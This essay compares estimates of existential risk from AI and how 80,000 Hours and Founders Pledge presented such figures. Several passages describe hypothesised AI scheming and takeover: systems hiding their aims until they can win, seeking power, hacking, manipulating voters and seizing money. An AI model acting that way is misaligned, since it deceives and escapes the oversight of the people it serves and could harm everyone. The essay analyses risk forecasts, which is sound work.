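In spring 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that eight weeks of reading and argument barely changed either group's views. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. When the researchers then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including the death of half the population and very low human well-being, the medians were 40% and 30%. Changing the event and the period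 had reduced the ratio between the medians from more than 150:1 to 4:3. The groups also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with medians of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics.

### The figures side by side

| Estimate | Event | Period | Respondents and method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI, by way of six premises | By 2070 | One person, multiplying six credences | About 5% |
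| Carlsmith, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | One person, no new credences for the premises | Above 10% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | By about 2120 | One person's judgement | About 10% |
| AI researchers, 2022 survey | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment from AI advances | None given | Median of 149 survey answers | 5% |
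| AI researchers, 2023 survey | The same | None given | Median of 1,321 survey answers | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | The same | Within 100 years | Median of 655 survey answers | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2100 | Median of 29, after team discussion | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | The same | By 2100 | Median of 88, after team discussion | 0.38% |

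The estimates from Carlsmith, Ord, the surveys and the tournament never cover the same event over the same period, so rows match on both only when they come from the same project. Ord's estimate and the survey's 100-year question come closest, since their end dates are three years apart. But the survey question covers any disaster caused by advances in AI, such as a plague that terrorists design with an AI's help, while Ord's 1 in 10 covers only unaligned AI.

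### Which conversions are legitimate

A reader can safely treat these figures as minimums for broader outcomes and longer periods. Someone who gives extinction a 3% chance must give existential catastrophe, which includes extinction, at least a 3% chance over the same period. Extending the period can't lower the risk either, so Carlsmith's 5% by 2070 implies at least 5% by 2120. AI Impacts makes the same kind of inference when it goes from a 5% chance within 100 years to at least a 5% chance over all time.

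Converting one figure into an estimate of something else requires a further assumption. Suppose an advisor wants to know what Ord's 10% risk by 2120 implies for 2070. If the risk is the same every year, a 90% chance of getting through the century means a 94.9% chance of getting through each half, because 94.9% of 94.9% is 90%. The risk by 2070 is then 5.1%, the same as the product of Carlsmith's six credences. This match doesn't show that the two men agree, because the risk from AI depends on when advanced systems arrive, so there is no reason to expect it to be steady. If three quarters of Ord's risk fell before 2070, his figure for that date would be 7.5%.

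Aird's database converts estimates of total risk to a common period by assuming that risk is constant over time. It turns a 2008 conference survey's 19% chance of extinction by 2100 into 20.47% per century, which looks more exact than the original. Hadshar handles a similar conversion better. To get a figure for 2070 from the Future Fund's estimates, she assumes that the probability of AGI rises linearly from 2043 to 2100. She states this in a footnote, so readers who expect AGI sooner can redo the calculation.

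No such calculation can turn the tournament's 3% for extinction into a figure for existential catastrophe, because the experts weren't asked how likely a permanent disaster would be to leave more than 5,000 survivors.

Medians and means don't convert into each other. Answers to the 2023 survey's main question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Comparing that mean with the tournament's medians makes the surveyed researchers look more than three times as worried as using the survey's median would.

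Predicting other people's opinions about an event is different from estimating the probability of the event itself. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel what share of their fellow panellists would say, in 2030, that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute reported as the probability of that scenario. A reader objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), and the institute changed its report to match the question it had asked.

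### How a trillion dollars became a tenth of humanity

Forecasters in the tournament also estimated the chance of a smaller disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The medians for 2100 were 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. Hadshar's table of results lists these beside other people's forecasts, including "Carlsmith, 2070, ~14%".

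Carlsmith never estimated the chance that a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, would die. A footnote to the table lists his first four premises with their credences, which confirms that the table's number is the product of those credences, 13.5%. But the fourth premise requires only that AI systems do more than $1 trillion of damage. Power-seeking systems could do that by crippling banks and power grids, with few deaths or none.

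Carlsmith's estimates imply at most a 13.5% chance that power-seeking AI kills 800 million people by 2070 in the way his premises describe, because that many deaths would certainly do more than $1 trillion of damage. They set no lower limit above zero, because people could lose control of the world without dying in large numbers. Yet in the table, the 14% seems to support the AI experts' 12% and to be more than six times the superforecasters' figure.

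The write-up includes a warning that the other forecasts may use different definitions, and a footnote shows the problem, but someone who copies only the row will leave out both. The extinction row has the same weakness, since it lists Carlsmith's 5% and the clarification that he was estimating existential catastrophe appears only in a footnote.

That row also gives 0.0005% for James Fodor, a critic of Ord's estimate. Aird records Fodor's figure as 0.05%, a hundred times higher. Written as a proportion, 0.05% is 0.0005, so someone may have added a percent sign to the proportion without converting it.

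### Whether the figures are independent

Aird warned in 2020 that the estimates in his database were "unlikely to be very independent", because many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers and discussed the subject at length. Agreement among these estimates would therefore be weaker evidence that they are right than agreement among estimates made separately.

The figures that advisors cite are linked in similar ways. Carlsmith took his definition of existential catastrophe from Ord. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, paid for the tournament's follow-up study, and Rosenberg and colleagues found their worried participants through Open Philanthropy's staff and the wider effective altruism community. That group's 20% is therefore not an independent check on Carlsmith's estimate.

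The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys are the most independent of the groups. Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. However, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, found that many are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. The people who know the arguments best are less independent, since they have often learned them from each other.

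Who answers a survey can change the result more than any argument does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at an event on the subject at Harvard a slightly altered version of the main AI Impacts question. Their median answer before the event began was between 40% and 60%. Because they had chosen to attend, their answers don't show what AI researchers or the public think.

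Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. The models' training text probably included many of the estimates described here, so a page that cited their 10% figure as independent evidence would be counting the same opinions again.

### How the forecasters' records have held up

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2070 or 2100, but the same kinds of people have also predicted how fast AI would improve. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of those predictions with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

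One of the largest errors was about mathematics. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. These are seven famous questions that carry a $1 million prize each. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had expected faster progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

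Other assessments rated the forecasters as more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared median predictions for a set of AI benchmarks with the results and found most of them close. The exception was a cybersecurity test, where forecasters expected 62% and the best model reached 82%. Some people overestimated progress instead. Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave Carlsmith one of his highest risk estimates, helped write the scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Todd still ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

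These records are better evidence about timing than about danger, since someone can be wrong about when powerful AI will arrive and still be right that people will contain it. A follow-up survey of the tournament's participants gives a rough idea of how much timing matters. The superforecasters who replied had given a median 0.225% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and this rose to 1% when they were asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. One person who held both views would have to think AGI by 2070 no more than 22.5% likely, though a group's medians need not be consistent in this way. The AI experts' figure rose from 2% to 6% on the same assumption. A reader who thinks the superforecasters were badly wrong about timing therefore has reason to raise their figure about fourfold, to 1%, which is still a sixth of the experts' figure on that assumption.

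### Newer figures

The most recent numbers are no easier to compare. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% as of March 2026, with AI responsible for about three percentage points. That is close to what the tournament's AI experts estimated in 2022.

Individual researchers at AI companies have given much higher figures. Klainerman (2026) collects several in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but gave no time frame in the statement Klainerman cites. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. An average of the three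 would have no clear meaning because one has no time frame and another is conditional.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes how, in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. This may allow a better comparison, because the 2022 tournament produced forecasts of 12% and 2.13% for a similar event. If the two questions cover the same period, readers can see how far opinion has moved.

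## 80,000 Hours: from a range to about 10% and back to a range

80,000 Hours has rewritten its problem profile on AI several times since 2016. In 2017 it put the risk of catastrophe at between 1% and 10%, and it later settled on a single figure of about 10%. Since 2025 the profile has reported a much wider range of other people's estimates and given none of its own. These estimates covered different kinds of catastrophe, so they don't show whether 80,000 Hours became more or less worried.

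| Part | 2017 edition | Later wording, before August 2022 | 2022 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | 1% to 10% | "Something like 10%" | "Around 10%" | None of its own |
| Event | "Serious catastrophe" from machine intelligence | "Severe, even existential catastrophe" from machine intelligence | Existential catastrophe from AI of any kind | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI |
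| Period | 100 years | 100 years | 100 years | By 2070 for Carlsmith and those who read his report; other dates or none for the rest |
| Conditions | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Whose belief | 80,000 Hours | 80,000 Hours | 80,000 Hours, drawing on other people's estimates | Each person or group separately |
| Spread | The range itself | None | Experts from 0.5% to "much higher than 50%" | Reviewers from 0.00002% to above 77% |

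### From 1–10% to "something like 10%"

80,000 Hours launched its first AI profile in April 2016. Its announcement, *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016), gives no probability of catastrophe. It mentions only that many experts saw "a significant chance" of machines surpassing human abilities this century.

The range of 1% to 10% comes from the 2017 edition by Robert Wiblin, then research director at 80,000 Hours. It was his team's estimate of the risk of "a serious catastrophe caused by machine intelligence" within 100 years. He scored the problem 15 out of 16 for scale and estimated that doubling the work on it would cut the risk by about 1%. The field then had about $10 million a year in funding, so by these estimates another $10 million a year would have lowered the chance of a catastrophe by 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points.

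Wiblin doesn't define "serious catastrophe", and how his range compares with Carlsmith's estimates depends on the definition. If the term means an existential catastrophe, Carlsmith's original 5% falls inside the range. If it also includes disasters that humanity recovers from, the closer match is Carlsmith's 13.5% for a trillion-dollar disaster by 2070, which is above Wiblin's range even though it covers a period only about half as long.

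The edition also doesn't say how much safety work the range assumes. It could assume that the field keeps growing or that nobody new joins it. Wiblin wrote that catastrophic accidents were "much more likely" without enough research on controlling such machines, so the risk could be very different in the two cases. Someone choosing a career would want to know which case the range describes.

80,000 Hours based the profile partly on interviews. Wiblin lists Nick Bostrom, the Skype co-founder and donor Jaan Tallinn, Jan Leike of DeepMind, and Nate Soares, who later gave Carlsmith the highest estimate he received. Wiblin doesn't explain how the team got from those conversations to 1–10%. He concedes that 80,000 Hours wasn't the best qualified to judge, but adds that it had mostly agreed with "those who are more worried than less".

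Other writers have quoted two different figures from 80,000 Hours. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, the critic of Carlsmith's method, quoted a summary that put the chance of "a severe, even existential catastrophe" at 1% to 10%. *Public explainer on AI as an existential risk* repeats that phrase but gives "something like 10%" and credits the figure to a "team of AI experts". A commenter on the essay mentioned the 2022 AI Impacts survey and pointed out that 80,000 Hours had a newer article.

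The range therefore came first, and 80,000 Hours most likely switched to 10% before its new profile appeared in August 2022. The quotations don't give a more exact date. Bensinger called his source a 2017 summary, so he may have copied an old version of the page after 80,000 Hours changed it.

The new figure was higher as well as simpler. The midpoint of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, or about 3% if measured in multiples, since 3% is roughly three times 1% and a third of 10%. Moving to 10% therefore raised the central estimate about two- or threefold, and readers no longer learned that 80,000 Hours had once thought 1% was reasonable.

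### Whether the range understated what specialists thought

Bensinger thought the top of the range was too low. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares ran, and had complained to 80,000 Hours about the figure in 2017. He repeated the complaint in 2021, in a comment on Carlsmith's draft.

Bensinger's evidence was a claim he had written down in September 2017, after private exchanges with researchers. It concerned the AI safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. He believed that at least 80% of them would give more than a 10% chance that the future would permanently lose much of its value because people failed to solve some technical safety problem.

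If Bensinger was right, 80,000 Hours was implying to newcomers that four out of five specialists had given estimates outside the credible range. He accepted that a whole field can be mistaken and that an advisor may disagree with it, but he thought 80,000 Hours should have told readers about the disagreement and argued its side. He also objected to the idea that a cautious forecaster should prefer low numbers, writing that "uncertainty isn't an argument for optimism." If AI is hard to predict, he argued, the range should be wider in both directions.

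Bensinger suspected that people gave low numbers partly to avoid sounding like cranks. It is easier to say that a disaster is unlikely but worth preventing than to say that it is likely. He gave another example from 2016, when Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy wrote that there was "at least" a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. That was enough to justify Karnofsky's plans, but readers never learned how high his estimate went, and they remembered the lowest number he considered reasonable.

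Bensinger's claim and the 80,000 Hours range aren't exactly comparable. His claim had no end date, while the range covered 100 years. His claim was also about losing much of the future's value, a stricter test than a "severe" catastrophe, which makes the gap he described more striking. The range may also never have been meant to summarize the field. Bensinger thought it was mainly the median view within 80,000 Hours after its staff had talked to experts. The wording "We estimate" fits that reading, but a newcomer could easily have missed the distinction.

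Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted the evidence for Bensinger's claim and offered to bet against the claim. He thought it was false in 2021 and had probably been false in 2017 too.

Carlsmith replied that Bensinger's account of researchers outside MIRI was "in some tension with my own evidence", which included conversations with specialists while he was writing the report. He also didn't think AI safety researchers deserved as much deference as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Climate scientists have detailed models and a well-understood mechanism, whereas people often go into AI safety because they already think the risk is high. He agreed that low numbers can mislead, and that someone deciding what to work on should pay attention to the high estimates. But he wanted to keep that decision separate from his best guess, because exaggerating a risk to be on the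 safe side also misleads people.

Another commenter argued that selection could bias surveys of the field. If people's estimates were right on average but varied a lot, and only those who arrived at more than 10% took jobs in AI safety, a survey would find a median above 10% even if the true risk were 5%. The commenter added that selection might instead make the field's estimates more accurate than everyone else's, if people who were better at spotting danger early joined first. Bensinger accepted that selection mattered, but still thought that if 80% of a field put the risk above 10% and the true figure was lower, something had gone badly wrong with the field.

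Bensinger then ran a survey to test his claim, and *Existential risk from AI survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports answers from 44 people. He contacted staff at his five organisations and Open Philanthropy, and people who had recently been at OpenAI. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been, for each of two reasons. The median answer was 20% for too little technical safety research and 30% for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

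At least half the respondents therefore put the risk from too little research at 20% or more, at least double the top of the old 80,000 Hours range. One commenter noted that the results didn't fully match Bensinger's prediction and praised him for publishing them.

An organiser of another survey, with 75 respondents, posted its main results in the same discussion. That survey left out OpenAI and DeepMind but included many smaller groups, and asked for responses from people who had taken time to form their own views on the risk.

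| | Bensinger's survey | The other survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 44 | 75 |
| MIRI staff among those who named an employer | 5 of 27 | 1 of 43 |
| Event | Drastic loss of the future's value, from too little technical research or from AI not doing what its deployers intended | Existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by handling AI differently |
| Median, no end date | 20% for too little research; 30% for AI not doing what its deployers intended | 10% |
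| Median, next 50 years | Not asked | 5% |

The larger survey covered misuse of AI as well as failures of control, so its respondents should have given higher numbers than Bensinger's. Instead, their median was 10%, compared with 30% in Bensinger's survey.

The answers from MIRI staff explain some of this, since their median for Bensinger's question about AI not doing what its deployers intended was 70%. But the median among people who named a different employer was still 26%. Bensinger noticed that the other survey had respondents choose from a list, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. Some of his own respondents would have followed the earlier argument and known what he thought, which may have raised their answers.

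The larger survey is the better test of the 80,000 Hours range because its 50-year question can be used to estimate an answer for 100 years. A respondent's estimate for 100 years should be no lower than their estimate for 50 years and no higher than their estimate for all time. If respondents were consistent in this way, their median for 100 years was between 5% and 10%, which is inside the old range. This suggests that 80,000 Hours held a fairly ordinary view among people who had studied the question. But newcomers could not tell from a range that stopped at 10% how many specialists were above it. In the same survey, at least half the respondents put the risk at 10% or more when there was no end date.

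The discussion also gave some direct evidence for Bensinger's theory about social pressure. One commenter admitted to twice giving uncharacteristically low forecasts for the arrival of transformative AI to people who might be put off by high ones, and to feeling uneasy about giving high probabilities even in a survey thought to be anonymous. However, three earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower estimates than Bensinger's. If embarrassment were the main reason for low public numbers, those surveys should have produced high estimates too.

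### The 2022 profile and what it took from Carlsmith

80,000 Hours published a new profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, in August 2022 and was still updating it in March 2023. Benjamin Hilton (2022) based the profile's central argument on Carlsmith's and focused on the danger that what Carlsmith calls APS systems would seek power.

In the summary, Hilton gives "our overall guess" of the risk that AI will cause an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years as around 10%, based on "estimates from others using a variety of methods". He doesn't mention Carlsmith's 5% or his later "above 10%" there, although he thanked Carlsmith, among many others, for comments.

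It is also unclear how many people "our" includes. Hilton wrote that the profile mainly represented his own views, and that website director Arden Koehler and chief executive Howie Lempel "broadly agree with the takeaways". People can broadly agree that AI is a top priority while giving quite different probabilities. The guess is best cited as the organisation's, without assuming that Hilton or anyone else there would have chosen 10% on their own.

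The new figure covers a broader event than Carlsmith's estimate. Carlsmith counted only catastrophes from power-seeking AI, while Hilton also included ones in which AI worsened a war, helped people develop a dangerous technology or kept a totalitarian government in power. One of Carlsmith's reviewers, Eli Lifland, gave some idea of how much this might add. He estimated a 30% chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and 35–40% for any catastrophe involving AI.

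Hilton also extended the period from 2070 to about 2122, roughly doubling it. Carlsmith had raised his own estimate to above 10% in May 2022, three months before the profile came out. If Carlsmith was right, Hilton's figure had to be higher still, because it covered a broader event and a longer period. At a constant yearly risk, 10% by 2070 becomes almost 20% over a century, even before adding the other dangers. AI risk is unlikely to be that constant, but the example shows that a 10% estimate implies less risk in Hilton's summary than in Carlsmith's note.

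Hilton combined several people's estimates to reach his figure, which is close in size and date to Ord's 1 in 10 for unaligned AI by about 2120. He didn't present it as Carlsmith's view, but a reader who follows Carlsmith's argument in the profile and then sees 10% could easily assume that the number is Carlsmith's too. Under the five-part check, the figure is softened if it is read as a report of Carlsmith's view at the time.

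In the same passage as the 10% figure, Hilton wrote that 80,000 Hours was "very uncertain" and that more research could change the figure significantly. He added that some experts put the risk as low as 0.5% and others much higher than 50%, and that "we're open to either being right". This range shows how far experts disagree, unlike Carlsmith's range of 0.1% to 40%. Hilton was more exact about the size of the field, giving a 90% confidence interval for the number of people working in it.

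Someone can estimate the risk at about 10% without believing that the true figure is near 10%. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that the optimists are right and the risk is 0.5%, and a 20% chance that the pessimists are right and it is 50%. Their overall estimate is 10.4%, even though they are sure that neither side would accept a figure like that. Hilton doesn't describe his method, so 80,000 Hours may not have reached its guess this way. But an "overall guess" drawn from people who disagree this much could easily be a weighted average like this, and new evidence might then move it a long way towards one side.

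### Why the low end stopped at 0.5%

Hilton's 0.5% is 25,000 times the lowest estimate in Carlsmith's collection of reviews, Thorstad's 0.00002%. Two other reviewers also gave estimates below Hilton's. An anonymous reviewer gave less than 0.001%, and Ben Garfinkel gave 0.4%. Carlsmith had already published at least ten of the twelve reviews when the profile came out, and Garfinkel was among those who helped Hilton with the profile.

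This may be partly because the estimates cover different events and periods. The reviewers estimated the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070, so their answers only set a minimum for the risk from any kind of AI over a century. Someone in Garfinkel's position could easily give 0.5% or more for Hilton's broader question. It is harder to believe that Thorstad would, since his figure would have to rise 25,000-fold, but he could consistently think AI takeover almost impossible and still worry about a dictator using AI.

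Hilton may also have left out the smallest numbers because they made no difference to his guess. In the example of the optimists and pessimists, replacing the optimists' 0.5% with Thorstad's 0.00002% lowers the overall estimate only from 10.4% to 10.0%. High estimates have much more effect. Replacing the pessimists' 50% with 80% raises the overall estimate from 10.4% to 16.4%.

That would be a good reason to leave Thorstad out of the calculation, but it doesn't justify "as low as 0.5%" as a description of expert opinion. Readers will take 0.5% as the lowest figure any serious person gives. A 0.5% chance of existential catastrophe is still alarming, so readers who think even the optimists accept it will underestimate how much disagreement there was about whether the problem is real.

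One reader of Hilton's announcement asked where the upper figure, "much higher than 50%", came from, because such numbers seemed too high to be rational predictions. Others pointed to Soares and Evan Hubinger, who each estimated around 80%, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky. One of them conceded that estimates above 50% were probably far less common in academia and among researchers working on AI's capabilities. Hilton used the phrase "some experts" both for these people and for those who estimated 0.5%, without indicating how many were in either group.

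### The 2025 profile and its borrowed estimates

In 2025 Cody Fenwick and Zershaaneh Qureshi rewrote the profile as *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, using some of Hilton's text. They narrowed the subject to power-seeking AI, and 80,000 Hours covers AI-enabled power grabs and the gradual loss of human influence in separate articles. The profile is again about the event whose probability Carlsmith estimated, so his estimate and those of his reviewers apply to it directly.

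The summary no longer contains a probability. In a later section on how likely a catastrophe is, the authors write that they "feel very uncertain about this question" and report other people's estimates. The table compares the wording of that section, as of January 2026, with the original sources.

| Estimate in the 2025 profile | Comparison with the original |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith: 5%, later above 10% | Both figures kept; his own range and his warning that the 5% was "highly-unstable" dropped |
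| Carlsmith's reviewers: 0.00002% to above 77% | Event, period and spread kept, with every reviewer's answer in a note |
| Superforecasters who read Carlsmith's report: 0.3%, then 1% | Both stages kept; the change in the group's membership dropped |
| AI researchers in 2023: 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | Assumption that human-level AI will exist dropped |
| 2022 tournament: 3% among AI experts, 0.38% among superforecasters | Event and date kept; the definition of extinction dropped, and the experts' median described as an average |

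Most of these changes are small. Omitting the assumption behind the researchers' estimate makes it sound slightly firmer than the original, but the same survey also found a median of 5% when it asked about AI advances without that assumption. Calling a median an average could mislead readers more, since the mean in that survey was about three times the median. Still, the section includes Carlsmith's revision, the full range of his reviewers' estimates and the superforecasters' much lower figures, none of which appeared in Hilton's summary.

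The selection of estimates is a bigger problem. Every group median in the section is 5% or lower, and only individuals such as Carlsmith and some of his reviewers gave higher estimates. The section omits the surveys of safety researchers that followed Bensinger's complaint, which had medians from 10% to 30%. 80,000 Hours could defend the omission by arguing that worried people choose to work in the field. But Bensinger had asked it to tell readers when it departed from the specialists, and the new profile doesn't do that either.

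The choice also fits awkwardly with the authors' view of the risk. They write that evidence since those surveys suggests very powerful AI is closer than it seemed, and that this "likely raises the level of risk", but they don't say by how much or from what starting level. Yet a reader who averaged the group medians would get about 2%, a fifth of the 80,000 Hours figure from 2022.

Fenwick and Qureshi also removed the probabilities from the argument itself. They make five claims, four of which roughly match the content of Carlsmith's six premises. These four are that people will "likely" build advanced systems with long-term goals, that those systems "may" seek power, that they "could" succeed in disempowering humanity, and that people "might" build them without enough safeguards. The fifth is that the problem is neglected and more work would help, which Carlsmith left to others to argue.

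These words are easier to read than a row of percentages and don't suggest more precision than anyone has, but they hide where people disagree. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a permanent loss of human power, and the superforecasters gave 5%. Both would accept that AI systems "could" succeed. The profile supports this claim with a detailed story in which hundreds of millions of copies of one AI take over much of the economy and hide their aims until they can win. The story helps readers imagine a takeover, but it doesn't help them choose between 5% and 40%.

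The profile treats Carlsmith's other report, *Scheming AIs*, more carefully. It lists the report as one of two by Carlsmith that it draws on heavily, and cites it on whether training would discourage AI systems from making plans to gain power. The profile never quotes the report's estimate of about 25%, so readers can't mistake that figure for the chance of a catastrophe. However, its reading list says the report discusses why training "might be likely" to produce schemers, which is a little stronger than a 25% chance.

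By January 2026 Carlsmith appeared in the same list as a researcher at Coefficient Giving, the name Open Philanthropy had adopted two months earlier. 80,000 Hours was therefore still working on the page at the end of 2025, but the newest dated estimate in the section on likelihood was from 2023. In a note, 80,000 Hours warns that many of the reviewers' views have "likely shifted significantly" since they gave them.

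80,000 Hours has since added a broader introduction to the subject, *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026). Qureshi opens by asking readers to imagine life as a hunter-gatherer 15,000 years ago, and doesn't rest the case on Carlsmith's estimate. Writers who cite "around 10%" as 80,000 Hours' view should therefore date it to 2022 and add that it was a guess about the risk from AI of every kind over the following century.

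## Founders Pledge: from risk estimates to funds and named grantees

80,000 Hours published an estimate of the risk from AI and later withdrew it. Founders Pledge began with a single estimate for all global catastrophic risks combined, and it gave no probability of catastrophe when it announced new research on AI in 2024. It is still fairly easy to follow how its views on risk lead to funding, because it names the organisations it wants donors to support and publishes its fund's grants.

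### A floor of 1 in 100

The number comes from Founders Pledge's *Safeguarding the future report*, a summary of its existential-risk research last updated in 2019. Its researchers wrote that global catastrophic risk this century is "plausibly greater than 1 in 100", based on "the evidence, combined with expert surveys". The summary doesn't name the surveys, and the only estimate of the total risk it cites is one person's judgement, Toby Ord's, which appears in a note.

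The note gives Ord's estimate as about 1 in 12 and credits it to *The Precipice*, but the book gave 1 in 6 when it came out in 2020. Ord may have raised his estimate before publication, or someone may have copied the figure wrongly. Founders Pledge has kept the page online with a warning that some details may be out of date, though its "overall views remain unchanged".

A floor of 1% is compatible with Ord's 1 in 6 and with much higher figures. Founders Pledge could defend a low floor, since a donor who thinks the risk is only 1% may still think it well worth reducing. But readers tend to remember a minimum as if it were an estimate, as Rob Bensinger complained about Holden Karnofsky's "at least" 10%. The word "plausibly" weakens the claim further, because it allows for a risk below 1%.

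It is also unclear which event the number refers to. Founders Pledge labels the page an existential risk summary, but the sentence that gives the number is about global catastrophic risk, which has a lower threshold. A 1% chance of a global catastrophe is a much milder claim than a 1% chance that humanity never recovers.

The 1% floor covers biotechnology, nuclear war and climate change as well as AI. Founders Pledge considered biotechnology and AI the greatest threats but didn't divide the risk between them. AI makes up about 60% of Ord's total, and the same share of the floor would be 0.6%, though Founders Pledge didn't make that calculation. The summary gives a probability for only one specific danger, warming of more than 6°C, which it puts at 1 in 20 or higher. It adds that it is unclear whether climate change would cause a global catastrophe.

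Founders Pledge made a qualitative argument about the risk from AI. It argued that humans control the planet, while chimpanzees are endangered, because humans are slightly more intelligent, and that people would give up this advantage by building more intelligent machines. It added that existing systems often do what their designers specify rather than what the designers want. Such failures are usually trivial, but they could be very serious in a highly capable system connected to much of the world's infrastructure. Founders Pledge also warned that advanced AI could make one state unassailably powerful, a danger that Carlsmith's estimate excludes. It thanked Carlsmith, among others, for comments on the report, two years before he released his own estimate.

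The summary ends with five funding recommendations. Founders Pledge drew on research by current and former staff of Open Philanthropy, and disclosed that Open Philanthropy had given it unrelated grants. The recommendations included the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, for technical safety research, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown, for policy analysis. They also included the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting catastrophic risks, so Founders Pledge was asking donors to help fund better risk estimates as well as work to reduce the risks. Tetlock later co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament.

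### The 2024 guide in long and short forms

In June 2024 Founders Pledge published a separate guide to AI by its researcher Tom Barnes, who had worked on AI policy in the British government earlier that year. The guide has a 140-page technical report and a condensed report. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* summarizes the guide for donors in six points. Barnes (2024) gave the same points to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum in *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

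Neither announcement contains a probability of catastrophe. Barnes writes that general, highly capable AI is "likely" within a couple of decades and possible within a few years. He describes the dangers as "scaling up to and including catastrophic threats", but does not estimate their likelihood or define a catastrophe. The rest of the argument is that companies are racing to build these systems without enough caution, that governments are ill-equipped to stop them, and that philanthropists should therefore step in.

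The technical report draws more on Carlsmith than the announcements suggest. Matthew Barnett, who commented on the forum post, quoted a passage on whether "power-seeking APS systems" would permanently disempower humanity. APS is Carlsmith's term, and his fifth premise, to which he gave a probability of 40%, addresses the same question. In the quoted passage, Barnes expresses his doubt in words, writing that "it's not obvious" that the systems would succeed, because people may be able to pull the plug. He then describes how an AI might try, for example by hacking computers, manipulating voters, taking money from financial markets or developing dangerous technology.

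Barnes left all of this out of the announcements, which mention neither power-seeking nor the chance that people would stop it, so they omit both an alarming claim and its main caveat. A donor can accept their remaining argument, about reckless companies and weak governments, without having an opinion on AI takeover. Citing the announcement as Founders Pledge's endorsement of Carlsmith's 5% would overstate it. Barnes uses Carlsmith's steps in the technical report, but that doesn't commit Barnes to Carlsmith's credences either.

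The forum version also promises to show how donations can "cost-effectively reduce risks". To measure cost-effectiveness in the usual way, a donor would need to know how much risk a given sum removes, but the announcement doesn't estimate this or the initial level of risk. The website version promises only to help philanthropists achieve "outsized impact".

Barnett disagreed with several of the arguments. In the condensed report, Barnes compares AI companies to chemical firms that pollute rivers, because they profit while society bears the harm. Barnett replied that an existential catastrophe would harm the developers too, so fully informed and rational companies might have no incentive to race dangerously. He thought the deeper problem was that nobody can predict the long-term effects of using AI widely. That problem would call for more research into those effects, whereas Barnes's explanation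 suggests taxes or regulation.

Barnett's reply is only partly convincing. An executive might accept a 1% chance of dying in exchange for a fortune, but going ahead would impose the same risk on eight billion people who would receive much less in return. Although the executive shares the danger, most of the expected harm falls on others.

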